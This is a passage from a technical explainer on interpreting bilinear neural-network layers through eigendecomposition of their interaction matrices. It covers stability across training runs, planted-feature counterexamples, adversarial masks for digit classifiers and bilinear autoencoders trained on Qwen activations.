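Some normalization layers also subtract the average of the coordinates. This step is not invertible, so Sylvester's law does not guarantee that the numbers of positive, negative and zero eigenvalues stay the same. With two inputs, subtracting the average always leaves a multiple of (1, −1), which is the worked matrix's eigenvector with the negative eigenvalue, so the eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue can never be active. In early experiments with image classifiers, Pearce and colleagues got similar results when they included normalization layers and biases in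 the decomposition, but they give no figures.

The constant appended to the input to absorb biases is arbitrary, and changing it is another case of rescaling. For the worked layer with biases, appending a 10 instead of a 1 and dividing the biases by ten changes the eigenvalues from 4.68, 0.32 and −1 to about 3.02, 0.005 and −1. Two are still positive and one is still negative, as Sylvester's law requires.

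If Q is invertible, completing the square removes this choice. With c = ½Q⁻¹ℓ, where ℓ is the linear part of the output and k the constant,

xᵀQx + ℓ·x + k = (x + c)ᵀQ(x + c) + k − cᵀQc

The eigenvectors are those of Q, and the biases appear only as a shift of the input and a constant. In the example, ℓ = (3, 3) and k = 2, so c = (½, ½) and the output is

3((x₁ + x₂ + 1)/√2)² − ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)² + ½

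For x = (2, 1) this gives 24 − ½ + ½ = 24, as before. The method becomes awkward when ℓ has a component along an eigenvector whose eigenvalue is almost zero, because the shift in that direction is very large. It is better to leave that part of ℓ as a separate linear term.

### Similarity across training runs

If eigenvectors describe something a task reliably teaches a network, separately trained networks should have similar ones. Pearce and colleagues tested this in the ICLR paper by training digit classifiers of several widths five times each. They paired eigenvectors by rank and averaged the cosine similarities over the ten digits. The average for the top eigenvector was between 0.8 and 0.9 and was generally higher in wider models.

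The workshop paper used a more lenient comparison. For each positive eigenvector of a width-300 model, Pearce and colleagues found the best match in another model. The similarity with other width-300 models was around 0.9 for roughly the top five eigenvectors per digit. With width-30 models, it was between 0.5 and 0.6 for the top eigenvectors.

These numbers are well above what random vectors would give. Two random vectors with 784 entries, one per pixel, typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.03, and the best of 300 candidates averages only about 0.1. But this baseline is too easy to beat, since digit eigenvectors are mostly smooth patterns in the middle of the image and would overlap somewhat anyway. The best match among the eigenvectors for a different digit would be a fairer comparison.

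A cosine of 0.5 to 0.6 is also weaker agreement than it might seem, since it corresponds to an angle of 53 to 60 degrees. An input along one eigenvector activates the other only 25% to 36% as strongly as it would if the two were aligned. Pearce and colleagues point out that such vectors can still look alike and show examples for the digit 3. Visual resemblance is useful evidence that both models detect the same stroke, but it does not show that they respond to the same images.

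Even the higher figures are ambiguous, because nearly equal eigenvalues can make the eigenvectors differ when the functions are almost the same. In the earlier example with g = 0.02 and δ = 0.01, the top eigenvectors before and after the change have a cosine similarity of 0.92, while the two matrices, flattened into vectors, have a cosine similarity of 0.99995. A similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 between runs could therefore mean that they learned somewhat different functions or that they learned almost the same function with close eigenvalues.

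Comparing subspaces helps to separate these explanations. For two groups of m eigenvectors with projectors Π and Π̂, a convenient measure is

overlap = tr(ΠΠ̂)/m

which is the average squared cosine of the principal angles. It is 1 for identical subspaces and averages m/d for random ones in d dimensions. A high overlap is thus impressive for 10 eigenvectors out of 300 but not for 250. Group boundaries should fall at large gaps in the spectrum, since cutting through a cluster brings back the instability.

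A related experiment suggests that this distinction matters in practice. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* compares autoencoders trained on the activations of a language model, Qwen 3.5 (0.8B). Each learned dictionary entry is a quadratic function of the activations. When the autoencoders differed only in how strongly training rewarded sparsity, their individual entries agreed by only 15% to 50% after optimal one-to-one matching. The subspaces spanned by all the entries agreed by more than 90% when the sparsity levels were similar. These entries are not eigenvectors of an MLP layer, so the percentages do not apply to such layers. Measuring eigenvector and subspace agreement separately would show whether trained layers behave the same way.

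One can also compare interaction matrices without matching any eigenvectors. Their inner product is

⟨Q, Q̂⟩ = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢλ̂ⱼ(vᵢ·v̂ⱼ)²

and dividing it by the two Frobenius norms gives a cosine similarity. Every pair of eigenvectors contributes according to its eigenvalues, so arbitrary signs, swapped ranks and rotations within a degenerate eigenspace have no effect. If this score is high and the individual cosines are low, the disagreement comes mainly from the choice of eigenvectors. If both are low, the runs learned different functions. For individual eigenvectors, one should use absolute cosines, match them one to one, and match only eigenvectors whose eigenvalues have the same sign.

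All of these comparisons need a shared coordinate system. The internal coordinates of two separately trained networks have no natural correspondence, so Pearce and colleagues compared the eigenvectors' pixel images Eᵀv, where E is each model's own embedding matrix. These images can still differ between models that compute identical functions if the embeddings differ by a stretch that differences in W and V cancel, just as diag(1, 2) changed the eigenvectors of the worked matrix. Decomposing the pixel-space matrix EᵀQE avoids this problem because that matrix is the same for any two models that compute the same output from the pixels.

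## Whether eigenvectors match the features a model uses

The eigenvector terms add up exactly to the layer's output for every input. In their workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues count this as an advantage over sparse autoencoders, which leave part of the activations unexplained. But an exact sum does not make the individual terms meaningful, and it is not a reason to prefer eigenvectors to neurons, whose terms also add up exactly.

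The claim that the terms of an eigendecomposition are meaningful needs its own evidence. A simple test is to build an interaction matrix from known features and check whether its eigendecomposition recovers them.

### Two overlapping features

Let a and b be unit vectors with a cosine of 0.5, so that they meet at 60 degrees. Suppose the output along u is (a·x)² + (b·x)², with both features equally strong. The interaction matrix is then Q = aaᵀ + bbᵀ, and

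Q(a + b) = (1 + ½)a + (½ + 1)b = 1.5(a + b)

Q(a − b) = (1 − ½)a + (½ − 1)b = 0.5(a − b)

The eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5, and the unit eigenvectors are (a + b)/√3 and a − b. Neither eigenvector is one of the planted features. The first lies halfway between the two features, 30 degrees from each.

| Input | Output | Term for the sum | Term for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.25 | 1.125 | 0.125 |
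| b | 1.25 | 1.125 | 0.125 |
| a + b | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| a − b | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first term alone gives 90% of the output when one feature is present and all of it when both are. An analyst who kept only this term would approximate the output very well and might conclude that the layer detects a single feature. A good low-rank approximation is therefore evidence that an output is simple, but not that its leading eigenvectors are features.

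Reducing the overlap does not solve the problem. If the cosine is c, the eigenvalues are 1 + c and 1 − c, and the eigenvectors are still the normalized sum and difference for every nonzero c. At c = 0 the eigenvalues are equal, so the eigenvectors are arbitrary. A difference in strength helps more. If the output is 4(a·x)² + (b·x)², again with a cosine of 0.5, the top eigenvector is within 7 degrees of a. The second is still 37 degrees from b because it must be perpendicular to the first. When the strengths are close, the eigenvectors mix even nearly perpendicular features. For a cosine of 0.05 and a 10% difference in strength, the top eigenvector is 22 degrees from the stronger feature.

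Requiring perpendicular vectors becomes more costly as the number of important eigenvectors grows. Once the first k eigenvectors are fixed, the next one must lie outside their span, so its cosine with a unit feature f is at most

√(1 − |Πf|²)

where Π projects onto that span. If f has no particular relation to the earlier eigenvectors, |Πf|² averages k/d. In 512 dimensions, this limits the cosine to about 0.99 after 10 eigenvectors, 0.90 after 100 and 0.71 after 256. The calculation supports a caveat in the ICLR paper, where Pearce and colleagues expect orthogonality to limit interpretability when the spectrum has high rank.

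A layer can also respond to more features than its input has dimensions, but Q has only one eigenvector per dimension. For example, three unit vectors in a plane at 0, 60 and 120 degrees give a Q of 1.5 times the identity matrix. All three directions affect the output, but they cannot be told apart from any other direction in the plane using Q alone.

### The same function from different squares

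As noted earlier, it is the analyst who requires the vectors to be perpendicular. Without that requirement, we can replace a and b, for any angle φ, with

cos φ a + sin φ b and −sin φ a + cos φ b

without changing the sum of the two squares. At φ = 0 these are the planted features. At φ = 45 degrees they are the eigenvectors, scaled by the square roots of their eigenvalues. Every angle in between gives another exact description, usually with vectors that are not perpendicular.

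When eigenvalues have opposite signs, we can also mix positive terms with negative ones. The second neuron of the worked layer computes

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)² = (x₁ + ¼x₂)² − (x₁ − ¼x₂)²

The first version uses perpendicular directions, while those in the second are only 28 degrees apart.

Berkes and Wiskott encountered the same freedom when they used quadratic forms to model cells in the visual system. They showed that the two-layer network equivalent to a quadratic form is unique only up to an arbitrary orthogonal transformation of its excitatory and inhibitory units. Even a quadratic form that fits a cell's responses perfectly therefore does not determine which filters come before the squaring. They also found most eigenvectors beyond the first and last few hard to interpret, although their eigenvalues were not negligible. In one of the two functions they displayed, the third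 eigenvalue was 72% as large as the first.

The project page *analysis of inhomogeneous quadratic forms as receptive fields* describes a quadratic function by its best input and the changes to that input that barely affect the output, rather than by a particular set of squares. For one function, it shows the first five such changes, which correspond to phase, rotation, position, curvature and size. These descriptions do not depend on how the function is written. In the planted example, the function's best input is (a + b)/√3, even though that vector is not a feature.

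According to Berkes and Wiskott, an output far outside the function's normal range is a sign that the best input is unrepresentative of the data.

### Eigenvectors with several meanings

Interpretability researchers call a direction monosemantic if it has one meaning and polysemantic if it has several. Pearce and colleagues found a clear polysemantic case in their MNIST classifier. The second positive eigenvector for the digit 1 shows a 1 with one slant in its positive entries and a 1 with a different slant in its negative entries. Because the layer squares the dot product of the input and the eigenvector, either slant raises the score for 1.

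Training on images has little reason to separate the two slants. If p and q are the dot products of the image with the two patterns, the eigenvector's term is proportional to

(p − q)² = p² + q² − 2pq

This differs from two separate squares only in the pq term, which matters only when both patterns are present. An image of a single 1 has one slant, so the difference rarely shows up in the training data.

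The same argument applies to larger groups of features. Pearce and colleagues imagine a version of MNIST in which each digit occupies only one quadrant of the image, and they expect single eigenvectors to contain features for all four quadrants. If at most one of four dot products is nonzero at a time, the square of their sum equals the sum of their squares, so one neuron can replace four without any error on the data. Language models may be especially likely to combine features this way, because each input contains only a few of the many possible tokens and features.

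In the planted example, the layer squared two features separately and the eigendecomposition combined them. This mixing instead comes from the layer, which adds several patterns together before squaring, and the eigenvector correctly represents their sum. Writing Q as a different sum of squares would not separate the patterns, because Q contains only their sum. Separating them requires information about which patterns occur together in real inputs.

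The language-model evidence is similar but less clear. Pearce and colleagues describe most eigenvectors for the token "swim" as having one meaning, but call the top positive one "somewhat polysemantic" because it responds both to phrases such as "love to" and to putting on clothes. Sorting the most strongly activating inputs by the sign of v·x can help detect such mixtures. It would separate the two slants of a 1, which give v·x opposite signs, but not two meanings that give it the same sign.

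One feature can also be spread over several eigenvectors, as in the planted example, where an input equal to the vector a activates both eigenvectors. Pearce and colleagues did not study which eigenvectors tend to be active together, but left this for future work.

### Adversarial masks

The evidence so far comes from looking at eigenvectors and the inputs that activate them. Pearce and colleagues also tested whether eigenvectors can predict the effect of changing an input. They used eigenvectors of a digit classifier to build adversarial masks, which are patterns that cause misclassification when added to an image. They built the masks from the weights, without additional training or model runs. Attackers often find such patterns by optimization, which involves running the model many times.

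Adding an eigenvector for the digit 3 to an image might make a classifier label it a 3, but it could also activate the overlapping eigenvectors of other digits. Suppose a and b from the planted example are eigenvectors for two different digits. Adding a to an image raises the image's dot product with a by 1, but also raises its dot product with b by 0.5.

The pseudoinverse corrects for this overlap. Given a set of linearly independent eigenvectors, it supplies one mask per eigenvector, whose dot product is 1 with that eigenvector and 0 with the others in the set. For a and b, the mask for a is

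a* = (4/3)a − (2/3)b

which satisfies a·a* = 1 and b·a* = 0. Pearce and colleagues applied this to the top ten positive eigenvectors. The subtraction helps to explain why their mask for a 3 did not look like a 3, although the original eigenvector did.

The effect of a mask also depends on the image. Adding ε times the mask changes the eigenvector's term by

λ(v·x + ε)² − λ(v·x)² = λ(2ε(v·x) + ε²)

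If v·x is negative, the mask raises the score for 3 only when ε is greater than 2|v·x|, and a weaker mask lowers it. The mask may also change activations along the many eigenvectors outside the chosen set, including those with negative eigenvalues.

The first test used a model trained with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.15, which should make it more robust. As a control, Pearce and colleagues randomly shuffled the pixels of each mask. They averaged results over masks from the top three eigenvectors for the digit 3. The real masks lowered accuracy significantly more than the shuffled ones and caused more images to be classified as a 3. The paper plots these results but does not give the accuracy figures in its text.

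Shuffling is a weak control because it keeps the pixel values but destroys the strokes. Many smooth, digit-like patterns would probably do better than a shuffled mask. A fairer comparison would be a mask made from the average image of a 3 minus the average image of the other digits.

Even a very effective mask would not show that an eigenvector is a feature. In the planted example, a unit input along the mixture (a + b)/√3 gives an output of 1.5, which is more than the 1.25 given by a unit input along either real feature, a or b. To identify features, an experiment would have to show that changing the input along one direction affects only one recognizable property.

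### Overfitting at the edge of the image

The second test is stronger evidence that eigenvectors are useful. Pearce and colleagues used the stray edge values, described earlier, in the eigenvectors of unregularized models to build masks confined to outer pixels that are lit in fewer than 1% of images. These masks also lowered accuracy more than the random control did, and caused more images to be misclassified as the chosen digit.

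Here the eigenvectors revealed a weakness that testing on ordinary images would mostly miss, and the attack confirmed it. Pearce and colleagues point out that someone who had seen the pattern could draw such a mask by hand. They relate the result to work by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who argued in 2019 that adversarial examples can exploit patterns that do predict the label but are not robust.

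The eigenvectors also made it possible to compare remedies. Adding dense Gaussian noise to the training images worked best, while spatially smooth noise performed worst among the types of image noise. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, left the edge patterns in place even at rates above 0.5. Shifting, rotating or blurring the images changed the shape of the patterns without removing them.

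This success does not depend on each eigenvector being a separate feature, because any set of vectors spanning the same subspace would have shown the suspicious pixels. The eigenvectors made those pixels convenient to find because the directions with the greatest effect come first.

### Using several outputs at once

A single interaction matrix cannot distinguish the planted features from their mixtures, but a second one can. Suppose the layer also has an output in which b is twice as strong:

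Q₁ = aaᵀ + bbᵀ and Q₂ = aaᵀ + 2bbᵀ

The mask a* from the previous example satisfies Q₁a* = a, because its dot products with a and b are 1 and 0. Within the plane of the two features, this means that Q₁⁻¹a = a*. Multiplying by Q₂ gives

Q₂Q₁⁻¹a = Q₂a* = a

Similarly, Q₂Q₁⁻¹b = 2b. The eigenvectors of Q₂Q₁⁻¹ are therefore exactly a and b. They need not be perpendicular because this product is generally not symmetric. The method uses no data, but the features must have different relative strengths in the two outputs. If Q₂ were a multiple of Q₁, Q₂ would add no information.

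This simple version can recover at most as many features as there are input dimensions, and it requires all outputs to share the same features. For larger layers, one could decompose the whole bilinear tensor into a sum of rank-one terms. The neurons already form such a sum, so if it is unique, an exact decomposition with the same number of terms would return the neurons, which may be polysemantic.

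Finding output directions by singular value decomposition does not avoid the problem either, because the method still ends in perpendicular eigenvectors. Pearce and colleagues suggest sparse dictionary learning on the bilinear tensor as a way to drop this requirement. One version would look for a large set of directions f_b, not necessarily perpendicular, such that every interaction matrix Qₖ needs only a few of them:

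Qₖ ≈ Σ_b sₖ_b f_b f_bᵀ, with most of the numbers sₖ_b equal to zero

This approach could still work from the weights alone, but the result would be approximate and would depend on the dictionary's size, the strength of the sparsity penalty and the choice of output directions. Pearce and colleagues propose the idea but do not test it. The approach would also leave patterns mixed if the layer adds them together before squaring, because the weights contain no record of which patterns occur separately.

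Their workshop paper instead suggests combining eigenvectors with sparse autoencoders. The result would resemble a transcoder, a network trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input using sparse features. This would add the missing information about real inputs but also make the features depend on a dataset.

### Bilinear autoencoders

A more developed alternative keeps the quadratic algebra and learns the features from activations. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, trained networks whose dictionary entries, called latents, are quadratic functions. Latent i has a symmetric matrix Wᵢ and the activation zᵢ = xᵀWᵢx. The decoder uses the same matrices to approximate xxᵀ, the matrix of all products of pairs of coordinates:

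xxᵀ ≈ Σᵢ zᵢWᵢ

The follow-up paper, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026), distinguishes three hypotheses about these matrices:

- Under the quadratic hypothesis, each Wᵢ can be any symmetric matrix.
- Under the atomic hypothesis, each Wᵢ has the form wᵢwᵢᵀ, so the latent computes a single square, (wᵢ·x)².
- Under the composite hypothesis, each Wᵢ is a weighted sum of a few squares from a shared pool. In the experiments the pool had 16,384 entries, and each latent used about 16 of them on average.

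None of these hypotheses requires the vectors of different latents to be perpendicular. The paper treats them as working assumptions, not established facts about language models. Its sample code for the atomic version is slightly more general than the definition, because it multiplies two separate linear functions of the input, as a bilinear neuron does. A latent can therefore have one positive and one negative eigenvalue.

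Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on dense activations. Calculating the error directly would involve d² products, but since xᵀWᵢx = zᵢ, it simplifies to

‖Σᵢ zᵢWᵢ − xxᵀ‖² = zᵀKz − 2|z|² + |x|⁴

where Kᵢⱼ is the inner product of Wᵢ and Wⱼ. The 2026 version divides this error by |x|⁴.

The penalty for each latent is its Hoyer density. If z lists one latent's activations on n inputs, the density is

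(‖z‖₁/‖z‖₂ − 1)/(√n − 1)

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values and ‖z‖₂ is the ordinary length. It is 0 if the latent is active on only one input and 1 if it is equally active on all of them. Doubling every activation leaves the density unchanged, so training cannot lower the penalty just by shrinking the activations. In the 2026 version, each latent first subtracts a learned offset.

The data can distinguish the planted features, a and b, from the eigenvectors, even though Q is the same in either case. Suppose half the inputs equal a and the other half equal b. An atomic autoencoder with w₁ = a and w₂ = b has a relative error of 6%, and without offsets its latents have a density of about 0.86 for large n. With the two eigenvectors instead, the error is 38% and the density is 1, because each eigenvector responds equally to both features. The planted features therefore do better on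 both parts of the objective. Recovery is still imperfect, because among symmetrically placed unit vectors, the pair with the lowest reconstruction error is turned about 5 degrees outward from a and b, which reduces the remaining overlap.

### What the autoencoders found

Dooms and Gauderis trained their main autoencoders on activations from layer 18 of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Increasing the penalty lowered the density from 0.6 to 0.2 without worsening the reconstruction. To find multidimensional features, they added a bottleneck that encouraged related latents to group, then combined each group into one quadratic form. The eigenvectors of this form gave a three-dimensional subspace, in which they plotted real activations.

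One subspace arranged the first digits of years in an off-centre circle. A circle occupies a plane, and any two perpendicular directions in that plane describe it equally well, so it can be a mistake to ask which eigenvector "is" the feature. Dooms and Gauderis inspected about 50 candidates and found some nonlinear structure in roughly half. They judged this by eye and selected the most interesting cases for display, so the fraction is only a rough indication.

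The 2026 paper compares the three hypotheses on a newer Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters. In the layers tested, the quadratic version had the lowest reconstruction error, followed by the composite and then the atomic version. This order is expected, because each hypothesis allows everything that the stricter ones allow. Five dimensions captured most composite latents well, whereas the quadratic latents consistently had high rank. The low-dimensional structure therefore appeared only when the architecture required it, and the choice of hypothesis shapes the features much as requiring orthogonality shapes eigenvectors.

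Composite latents do not entirely remove the original problem. Some, such as one that responds to years, contained several non-perpendicular directions. The eigenvectors of such a latent are perpendicular, so they may again be mixtures of the real directions.

Uniqueness remains a problem too. Dooms and Gauderis found that autoencoders trained from different random seeds were over 99% similar as whole functions, but the individual latents agree much less in the comparisons described earlier. The algebra suggests why. If we flatten the matrices Wᵢ into the rows of one matrix 𝒲, the reconstruction is 𝒲ᵀ𝒲 times the flattened xxᵀ. Rotating the latents replaces 𝒲 with R𝒲, and

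(R𝒲)ᵀ(R𝒲) = 𝒲ᵀ𝒲

so under the quadratic hypothesis, only the sparsity penalty favours one set of latents over another. The stricter hypotheses rule out most rotations, because a mixture of rank-one matrices usually has a higher rank.

### What the autoencoders give up

Bilinear autoencoders lose two main advantages of the eigendecomposition, because they need training data and reproduce the activations only approximately. The experiments in both papers used about 8 million tokens of text for training. Like sparse autoencoders, bilinear autoencoders can miss mechanisms that never operate on the training text. After training, however, an analyst can study the geometry of each latent from its weights alone.

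They also describe the activations themselves and not what a particular layer does with them. For a bilinear layer, there is a simple way to connect the two. If we train the autoencoder on the layer's input, the output along u is

xᵀQx ≈ Σᵢ zᵢ⟨Q, Wᵢ⟩

where ⟨Q, Wᵢ⟩ is the inner product of the two matrices. Each latent then has a fixed weight in the output, and the formula contains no products of different latents. An ordinary sparse autoencoder on the same input would give a term for every pair of active features. The approximation error is at most ‖Q‖ times the reconstruction error ‖Σᵢ zᵢWᵢ − xxᵀ‖, with both measured in the Frobenius norm.

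The main experiments in both papers used Qwen models, whose MLP layers contain activation functions, so they did not test this connection. Neither paper tested how changing the latents affects the language model's behaviour, and both list such causal tests as future work. The latents may fit the activations better than perpendicular vectors would, but there is no direct evidence yet that the model uses them as separate features.
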